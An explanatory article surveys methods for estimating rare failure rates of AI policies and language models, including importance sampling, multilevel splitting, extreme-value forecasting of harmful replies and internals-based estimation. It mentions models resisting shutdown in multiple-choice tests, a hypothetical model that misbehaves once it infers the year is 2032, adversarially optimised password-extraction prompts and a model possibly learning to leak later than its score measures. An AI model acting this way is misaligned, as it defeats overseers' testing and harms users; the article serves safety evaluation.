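Importance sampling is harder to apply to real traffic because nearly every moment is uneventful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test more often than real drivers do. Their method removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the safety-critical ones together, so that the uneventful moments don't obscure the rare but informative events. Weighting then corrects the measured crash rate for the added dangerous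 manoeuvres.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal from the policy's own failures. The tester runs a batch of tasks, keeps the failures, weights each by $P/Q$, and fits a new proposal to them. The tester then draws the next batch from this proposal, which produces more failures and so allows a better fit.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to language models solving school mathematics problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problem templates by varying the names and numbers. Failures were highly concentrated. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7, so a proposal that draws 2/7 more often finds most of the failures quickly. In the best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, importance sampling needed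 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to estimate the failure rate with the same accuracy. Models that all scored above 99.9% had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

Kim and colleagues counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers to the same problem was wrong. The savings grew with the number of answers, from 4-fold with four answers to 16-fold with 16 for one model and template. A majority vote removes most random errors and leaves those tied to particular numbers, which a proposal can learn to target.

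If failures are so rare that the first batch contains none, the method has nothing to fit, and the next batch is no better than plain sampling. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few observed failures, so their savings apply to failures that plain sampling could still find. Their proposal distribution adjusts each name and number separately, so it would be less efficient if a model failed only when two particular numbers appeared together.

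### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids the need for early failures by using a risk score, a continuous measure of how close a policy came to failing. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. With thresholds $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_m$, where a risk score $s$ of at least $t_m$ is a failure,

$$p = \Pr(s \ge t_1)\times\Pr(s \ge t_2 \mid s \ge t_1)\times\dots\times\Pr(s \ge t_m \mid s \ge t_{m-1}).$$

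If each of these probabilities is one in ten, four levels reach a failure rate of one in 10,000, and three more levels reach a rate 1,000 times lower. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the tester discards the runs below each threshold, copies those above it, and makes random changes to the copies that keep them above the threshold. Computation grows with the number of levels. It is therefore proportional to $\log(1/p)$, compared with $1/p$ for plain sampling, according to *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on a related method.

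Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often 12 language models produce extremely long outputs, which waste computing time. The risk score was the length of the output. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest outputs, all above 878 tokens. New prompts made by varying these gave a second threshold of 1,719 tokens, and a third round gave 8,118. In the last round, 33.5% of outputs reached the limit of 20,000. The estimate is

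$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335,$$

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have produced about one such output.

The rate applies only to the test prompts, which were random 40-token strings that no ordinary user would write. Eshra and colleagues found that generating the strings from a different model could change the estimate a hundredfold. They present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

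Splitting also depends on failures having near misses. If the risk score gives no warning of one kind of failure, the early rounds may discard the tasks that lead to it. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) describes how samples can become trapped in one region when a system fails in several separate ones, which makes the estimate inaccurate. The paper's version keeps samples that lead in several directions at each level.

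### Less safe variants of a language model

A tester may want to know how often a language model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The proposal is then a second model that produces such replies more often. A reply's weight is the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the second model would. Both probabilities are products over the reply's tokens, so small differences per token compound. If the second model makes each token of a 200-token reply 5% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

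In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used less safe variants of the model under test as proposals. To control the weights, they mixed the variant's probabilities for each token with those of the original model. They could also let the variant write only the start of a reply, because tokens that the original model writes itself leave the weight unchanged. They chose the settings with a form of the cross-entropy method.

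The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000 took about 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy, where a model agrees too readily with its user, and for made-up facts. It reduced the number of samples more for sycophancy, which was rarer.

Angell and colleagues also used plain sampling to show why such rates matter. They gave five small models 313 undisguised harmful requests and graded the replies with another language model. For each request, they compared each model's most likely reply with 10,000 random replies.

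| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which of two models is safer can depend on how many replies are sampled per request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests at about 1,000 replies per request. A developer who tested each request only a few times would have picked the less safe model for a service that answers the same requests thousands of times.

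Grader errors could account for some of the second column. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the actual rate of false flags was several times lower, at least on Olmo's replies.

Rewording a request could also change the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards, and for one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. A rate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use. The next section covers the further step needed to predict the worst case across many prompts.

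The accuracy of the lowest estimates is harder to judge. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 plain samples per request. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of that size has a 37% chance of containing no harmful reply, and they excluded requests where this happened. Some of their estimates were far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. Harmful replies to that request may be that rare, or the variant may have produced only harmful replies that the original model would almost never write.

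### Rarer events

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trained proposal could work at much lower rates. Angell and colleagues needed examples of harmful replies to build their proposals, but there may be no examples of a sufficiently rare event. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the original model, using a continuous signal that increases as the event becomes more likely. They also penalise the copy for moving too far from the original, and strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become uneven.

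The tests covered more than 300 events, such as the appearance of particular tokens in a text, whose true probabilities could be estimated independently and were as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates came within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but too rough to show that an update has halved the failure rate. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour in a long conversation is harder to define than the appearance of a token.

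### Extrapolating between two models

Logit Path Extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri published in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), does not use importance weights. It mixes a model with a less safe variant in different proportions and measures how often each mixture complies with a harmful request. They found that where this rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the original model's share increased. Suppose mixtures with 60%, 70% and 80% of the original model comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model, though the tester never measured a rate below 1 in 1,000.

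Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They checked whether the method could identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as plain sampling did, but needed up to 30 times fewer runs.

The 30-fold saving is for sorting requests into two groups. Estimates that were ten times too low for every request would have sorted them equally well, so the saving does not show how accurate the rates are. The method also beat importance sampling, but the proposal in that comparison was the less safe variant, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. More runs bring an importance-sampling estimate closer to the true rate, but they cannot correct an extrapolation if the real relationship is curved. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge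 that the straight-line relationship is an observation and may not hold in other settings.

### Tilting the distribution of replies

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a method from statistical physics. They give each reply a score $\phi$ and multiply its probability by $e^{-\lambda\phi}$, where the sign and size of $\lambda$ determine which replies become more common and by how much. To sample from this tilted distribution, they cut a reply at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new reply based on its score. They repeat this for several values of $\lambda$ and combine the samples, weighting them to undo the tilting.

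*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* applies tilting to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read. With the same number of generated tokens, plain sampling covered only the range of reading difficulty found in the training stories, while tilting went well beyond it. The paper's conference summary reports that 8 million generations were enough to study replies with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Many of the hardest texts were a single syllable repeated dozens of times. The model gave these texts a higher probability than a tester looking for long words and complex sentences might have expected.

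The lowest estimated rates are rough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%, although Dorman and colleagues think they are probably of the right order of magnitude. No one can check a rate of one in a hundred trillion by plain sampling. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the small changes the method makes to each reply, which rarely lead to an isolated kind of event. Dorman and colleagues say that if the score is zero for nearly every reply, the method needs a smoother substitute score to guide it.

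### Failures that the proposal misses

All these methods can badly underestimate the failure rate if they miss one kind of failure. Suppose a policy with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 fails in two equally common ways. The proposal produces the first kind in 20% of runs and the second in one run in a million. After 500 runs, the tester will almost certainly have seen about 100 failures, all of the first kind. The estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 9%.

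The estimator is still unbiased, but almost every individual test gives a rate that is too low. The second kind turns up in one test out of 2,000, with a weight of 50, and the estimate then jumps to 1,000 times the true rate. These few overestimates balance the many underestimates, so the average is right.

The usual checks do not reveal the problem because they use only the observed failures. One common check, the effective sample size, falls when a few observed weights dominate the rest. In the example, all 100 observed failures have equal weights, so the effective sample size would be at its maximum. Repeating the test with the same proposal would not help, because nearly every repetition would miss the same failures.

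An estimate of zero is an obvious warning. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compared several methods on an event with a known probability of about 9 in 100,000, and one method returned zero in 7.5% of runs. That method's estimates varied by more than five times the true value. An estimate that includes only some kinds of failure is more dangerous than an estimate of zero because it looks like a successful measurement.

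Testing a weaker version of a policy is especially likely to miss failures that come with greater ability. For example, a car that has only learned to drive slowly will not skid from taking a bend too fast. Uesato and colleagues say their method is insufficient if the finished policy fails in ways that look nothing like its earlier failures. Their estimates agreed with results from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, so the predictor had missed little in those two cases, but a tester who could run that many episodes would not need importance sampling.

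Kim and colleagues cap the importance weights by mixing some of the test distribution into the proposal. If one run in ten comes from the test distribution, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, the occasional overestimate would then be about 170 times the true rate instead of 1,000 times. But 500 runs would still have only a 0.3% chance of including the second kind of failure.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside importance sampling and using the plain estimate if it finds several failures. At worst this doubles the number of runs, and it protects against missing a common kind of failure. By the rule of three, ruling out a missed kind as frequent as 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 plain runs in which no new kind appears. Importance sampling therefore reduces the runs needed only for failures that the proposal can produce, and ruling out others takes as many runs as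 before. Testers can also use several proposals built in different ways, which helps only if they do not all miss the same failures.

High estimates are therefore more trustworthy than low ones. An unbiased estimate that cannot be negative has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times the true rate. So if the tester fixes the proposal before the final runs, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is good evidence that the true rate is at least 1 in 20,000, even if the proposal was poor. No similar guarantee limits how far an estimate can fall below the true rate. A developer could reasonably delay a release because of a high estimate alone, but a low estimate would need support from plain sampling or an independent reason to think the proposal covers all the important failures.

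## Forecasting the worst cases from near failures

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting both cause failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives this as a reason to extrapolate instead. The tester measures how close a policy comes to failing in a small test, then forecasts how close it will come in much wider use.

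Suppose two driverless cars each complete 1,000 test trips without a crash. One always stays at least two metres from other vehicles, while the other comes within 20 centimetres on several trips. The rule of three gives both cars the same upper bound on the crash rate because it counts only crashes. A risk score based on the smallest gap in each trip would distinguish them.

For a language model, the risk score can come from the probability that a given prompt causes a failure. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 1% of the time, a single reply will probably be harmless, but a tester can still measure that 1%. The tester wants to know how high this probability will be for the riskiest of the many prompts the model will receive in use. Realistic test conversations alone may not be enough to estimate it. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a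 model misbehaves in conversations like those in real use, loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Why extreme values follow a few patterns

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, after shifting and rescaling, that shape must be one of three:

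| Shape | Typical effect of ten times as many draws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Adds a roughly constant amount to the maximum | Exponential distribution |
| Fréchet | Multiplies the maximum by a roughly constant factor | Pareto distribution, often used for wealth |
| Reverse Weibull | Moves the maximum closer to a fixed limit | Uniform distribution |

In the Gumbel case, the maximum stays below $x$ with probability

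$$\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\big),$$

where $\mu$ sets the location and $\beta$ the spread. For large $x$, the probability of exceeding $x$ is therefore close to $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$. The maximum of $n$ draws exceeds a very high value about $n$ times as often as a single draw does, so the tail for a single draw has the same form. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > x) \approx a x + b.$$

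A tester can fit this line to the highest scores in a test and extend it to rarer ones.

The line is exact for an exponential distribution but only approximate for other distributions in the Gumbel group, such as the normal. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 once in 100 draws and 3.09 once in 1,000. The line through these two points puts the 1-in-100,000 value at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26.

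### From test prompts to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, use this line to forecast the highest failure probability among $n$ prompts in use from a test of $m$ prompts. They assume that both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Measure each test prompt's failure probability $p$. This can take many replies per prompt, though importance sampling can reduce the number. If the failure is one fixed sentence, the model's token probabilities give $p$ directly.
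2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and treat the $i$-th highest as one that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all prompts would reach. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the ten highest scores run from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, extend it to a share of $1/n$, and convert the score there back into a probability.

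Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt fails with probability 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 prompt with probability 0.01. The line through these two points gives the last two rows:

| Share of prompts at least this risky | $p$ | $-\ln p$ | Score $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

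Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.41 to the score, which divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5. The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. A straight line in $\ln p$ would multiply $p$ by ten with each tenfold increase, reaching $p = 1$ at a rarity of 1 in 100,000 and an impossible $p = 10$ at 1 in a million.

Small failure probabilities add up over many prompts, as they do over repeated uses of a policy. In the example, a test with one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would produce an average of 0.05 failures on the riskiest 1% of prompts, so it would probably find none there. With 100,000 prompts in use, the riskiest 1% would produce about five failures, with a more than 99% chance of at least one. Yet even on the riskiest prompt, the policy would typically fail only about 13% of the time.

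The choice of the Gumbel shape rests partly on an analogy with training. As a language model trains, the logarithm of its average loss tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing used. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more prompts resembles further training, because both search for a higher probability of some output. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line but doesn't establish that it will hold. They add that future work could test how well each of the three shapes fits.

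### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics to draw out harmful information. In most tests, $p$ was the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing that information. Jones and colleagues repeatedly drew a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts and a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast from the test set with the highest $p$ in the deployment set.

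Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, so it depended mostly on ordinary prompts. Forecasts based on the ten highest scores were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (about 50-fold), compared with 2.4 (about 250-fold) for the baseline. The forecasts based on the ten highest scores were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they falsely reassure developers.

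Although forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, 72% were within a factor of ten. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%, and *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives this figure. Measured as differences in probability, the average errors were all below 0.02, because the fixed sentences were usually very unlikely. Using 1,000 test prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error by a factor of nearly five (0.68 on a base-10 logarithmic scale) but barely helped the baseline.

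The baseline's forecasts of what share of prompts would exceed a given failure probability were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 on average, while the line's were off by a factor of six or seven. A modest error in predicting the failure probabilities of the worst prompts can become a very large error in predicting how many prompts exceed a given probability.

A smaller experiment, with deployment sets of up to 10,000 prompts, came closer to measuring actual harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each prompt and counted those containing a keyword from the dangerous answer. Their forecasts had an average logarithmic error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in use gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. In cases where a deployment prompt had a failure probability above 50% but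 no test prompt did, the forecast was above 50% three-quarters of the time.

They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18. For measures that combined ten questions, the baseline was about as accurate as their method.

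Forecasts can also help testers decide how to search for failures. With a fixed compute budget, a tester might choose between generating many prompts with a weaker model and fewer with a better one. In 63% of cases, the forecasts identified the option that found the riskier prompt, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

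The deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, since the line would be only somewhat longer on a logarithmic scale. From a test of 1,000 prompts, however, forecasting for a billion means extrapolating over six factors of ten, compared with two for 100,000. In the search experiment, forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. The tests also left out adaptive attackers and changes in the mix of prompts, which a later section discusses.

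Angell and colleagues object that this earlier work relied on hand-crafted proxies for harm. They instead used their importance-sampling estimates of the probability of a harmful reply, and report that extreme value theory applied to these estimates accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on new requests.

### Why a forecast can be wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error, measured as the forecast score minus the actual highest score, into three main terms:

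$$\text{error} \approx \text{noise} + \text{curvature} - \text{missing kinds}.$$

The noise comes from treating each high score as if its rarity were known. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 score, but it might be a 1-in-300 score in one test and a 1-in-5,000 score in another. The distribution of this noise is the same for every model, apart from its scale, so even a perfectly straight tail produces forecast errors.

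The noise usually makes the forecast too high. On a logarithmic scale, high scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, especially the highest one, so the fitted line rises too quickly. If the tail is exactly straight and the deployment set is 100 times as large as the test set, the average forecast is the highest score to expect from a deployment set 460 times as large as the test set. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecasts being too low only 34% of the time.

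An earlier version of *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes this bias as being in the safety-favorable direction. The later version warns against treating it as a safety margin, because its size depends on how many scores are fitted, how far the forecast extrapolates and the shape of the tail. Assigning slightly different rarities to the test scores can remove the average bias, but not the random error.

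Curvature means the tail bends away from the line. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line, as they did in the normal example, and too low if they rise faster. Training can change the curvature term because the shape of the tail depends on the model.

The forecast is also too low when the test leaves out a rare, risky kind of prompt. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken only above that layer don't detect it.

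If a kind of prompt makes up a share $\epsilon$ of all prompts, the probability that it is absent from the test but appears in use is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^n\big].$$

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of missing the trick, while 100,000 prompts in use would include it about ten times. In the worked example, the line would still give a highest failure probability of 0.13, but the true value would be at least 0.5.

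A low forecast therefore has the same weakness as a low importance-sampling estimate. A high forecast is also less trustworthy than a high importance-sampling estimate, because the forecast is biased and nothing limits how often it is far too high.

### Eleven models on toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

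With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 times the forecast, for Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and 246 times, for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

These figures make the method look worse than it would in most uses. The test had 44 prompts, less than half as many as the smallest test Jones and colleagues used, and the figures give only the deployment size with the largest error for each model. In a separate analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum applied a similar score to one small model, always with ten times as many deployment prompts as test prompts. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. The eleven-model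 result is good evidence that a forecast from a small test can fail badly on real prompts, but it doesn't show that forecasts from larger tests are usually too low.

### Training a model so that the forecast holds

If a model's behaviour on common prompts gives little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common prompts can predict the rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. At each training step, they split a set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, compare it with the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce

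$$\sum_j w_j\,(\text{forecast}_j - \text{actual}_j)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the deployment scores beyond the range of the test and $w_j$ is the weight on each. Another term discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

Training on this loss alone could make a model more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training can correct it either by lowering the highest deployment scores or by raising the test scores until the line is high enough. The main version of the method therefore uses a mask to block any upward adjustment to a score.

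In one experiment, a password game, a small language model called Qwen3-0.6B was told a secret password and instructed never to reveal it. Each prompt tried to extract the password. For each password, the test set had 44 prompts and the deployment set had 891. About 0.3% of prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model, so most test sets had none and most deployment sets had at least one.

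The method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training. The typical error fell from nearly 60-fold to less than twofold. Ordinary safety training, which simply lowers the probability of leaks, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. So did correcting the original forecasts with a formula fitted to past errors.

However, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, the model is safe enough on these prompts whether or not the forecast is accurate. The experiment shows that training can straighten a tail, but a forecast is more useful for a model that still poses some risk.

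The other experiment used a gridworld, a simulated grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of layouts contained traps. The new method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to improve the agent's score reduced it by a factor of 15. When both were given a correction fitted to past errors, the new method reduced the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary training by a factor of 26. The new method also raised the average score by 27% and reduced the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score by a factor of 3.5.

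Schwarzer and Niekum also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. It allows a prompt's risk score to rise back towards its original value, but penalises any increase beyond that. It also limits how far training can squeeze the scores together, because squeezing them would reduce the forecast error without straightening the tail.

On the toxic prompts (250 in each test set and 2,050 in each deployment set), this version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. In one set that Schwarzer and Niekum chose for its large initial error, the typical error fell from about 30-fold to fourfold. These results are the most relevant to real use because the prompts came from users and the models still answered normally. In earlier training runs on toxic prompts, the models' replies had collapsed, mostly into strings of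 asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence.

The method needs examples of the rare kinds of prompt during training, so a developer cannot train a model to fail predictably on an attack nobody has thought of. The experiments used the same kinds of task in training and testing. Training also requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of tasks. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests, for example as new groups of tasks arrive after release.

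### A predictable model can still be unsafe

A model that reveals its password to everyone is perfectly predictable, and in an early trial of the password game, training without the mask moved the model towards this outcome. This training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest leak probability from about 11% to more than 50%. Otherwise identical training with the mask lowered the highest leak probability to about three in a trillion but more than doubled the squared error, to 6.4. These runs kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout training. The final method, which draws a new split at every step, improved both safety and the forecast.

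Making an agent more predictable can also make it less capable. In one version of the gridworld experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum estimated each risk score from sampled episodes instead of calculating it exactly. With one episode per layout, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 6.5, but the agent's average score fell from about 0.76 to 0.16. With eight or 16 episodes per layout, both the forecast and the average score improved.

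Training can also lower a risk score without removing the danger it is meant to measure. In the password game, the score depended only on the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The version trained for predictable failures and the one with ordinary safety training leaked it in none of theirs. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the leak rate of these two versions below about 1 in 2,700 on these prompts, but the bound is weaker because each prompt supplied four replies.

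Individual prompts can become riskier even when the forecast of the highest risk is accurate. In the version that changes the model least, each of the 40 new sets of toxic prompts contained at least one prompt that had become riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten. In the set with the large initial error, the highest probability of an offensive first word still fell from 3.2% to 0.04%.

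## Estimating failure rates from a network's internals

The estimates so far come from running a policy and scoring what it does. A developer who has a neural network's weights can also examine the calculations inside it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the general problem low probability estimation. It starts from a network $M$, a formally specified distribution $D$ of inputs, and a property $C$ that equals 1 for outputs that count as failures and 0 for all others. The aim is to estimate

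$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

when this probability is too small to measure by plain sampling. "Formally specified" means that the distribution has an exact mathematical description. Ten words drawn at random from a dictionary qualify, but the prompts that users will write next month do not.

### Failures that a search cannot find

Importance sampling has to produce some failures before it can weight them. This is sometimes practically impossible, even when the failure rate is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit string called a hash. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash. If the network fails whenever the first 128 bits are all zero, finding one failure would take around $10^{38}$ attempts. But someone who recognises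 the function in the network's weights can treat each bit as a coin toss, which gives a failure rate of $2^{-128}$ without finding any failures.

*Low probability estimation*, a conference talk (Hilton, 2025), describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, a tester would have to write convincing documents from 2032, and a capable model might detect mistakes in them. Hilton suggests filling in uncertain details, such as the president's name, at random, so that at least a few of the possible documents would be convincing. The tester can then estimate the failure rate without finding those documents. If three units inside the network each check one detail, and the failure occurs when all three are active, the tester can estimate how often each is active and multiply those frequencies.

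*ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman's account of work at the Alignment Research Center, shows how estimating a failure rate from a network's internals could take far fewer runs than plain sampling. If a failure requires three independent conditions, and each holds for one input in a million, the failure rate is one in $10^{18}$. Plain sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to find one failure, but a few million runs are enough to measure the three conditions separately. Their rates can be multiplied to get the failure rate only if the conditions really are independent.

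### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition applies this idea to small language models. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which it calculates from the activations (the numbers) in its last internal layer. In their tests, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and a "failure" is the output of one chosen target token. The method has five steps:

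1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the last layer's activations each time.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the smallest departure from the average activations that would make the model output the target token, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into a part $a$ along this direction and a part $b$ containing everything else.
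5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which gives $n^2$ synthetic sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these for which the target token has the highest logit.

Suppose the target token appears only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusually high, and each is high independently on one input in 1,000. The true rate is then one in a million, so 10,000 runs would probably not include any failures. But they would include about ten high values of $a$ and ten of $b$. Pairing every value of $a$ with every value of $b$ gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 produce the token, and this matches the true rate.

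For any given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target token form a single interval. A computer can therefore sort the values of $a$ and count how many fall in the interval for each $b$, which is faster than checking every combination. This way, 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion combinations with little more computation than the runs themselves require.

The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. In an idealised case with a failure rate of one in a billion, an even split reduces the number of runs needed from about a billion to about 32,000. If $b$ matters twice as much as $a$, it takes about 100,000 runs. If only one part matters, the method has no advantage over plain sampling.

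The method can also be wrong no matter how many runs it uses, because uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If high values of $a$ and $b$ tend to occur on the same inputs, the estimate will be too low, even if the two are uncorrelated overall. When Wu and Hilton used many more runs, the method's accuracy stopped improving while it was still worse than importance sampling, and they attribute this to the assumption of independence.

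### A comparison with importance sampling

Wu and Hilton compared their methods on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random English words, random Spanish words and fragments of Python code. They drew each token in an input independently. For most combinations of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true rates with 4.3 billion runs per combination, then allowed each method about 65,000 runs.

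Both importance-sampling methods use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the target's logit. The simpler method samples helpful tokens more often, choosing each token independently of the others. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together. A further baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

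Converting Wu and Hilton's average squared logarithmic errors into factors gives the typical error of each method:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7-fold | 13.7-fold | 14.0-fold |
| Normal distribution | 11.1-fold | 11.9-fold | 12.4-fold |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1-fold | 9.2-fold | 9.3-fold |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4-fold | 6.0-fold | 7.5-fold |
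| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1-fold | 5.9-fold | 5.3-fold |

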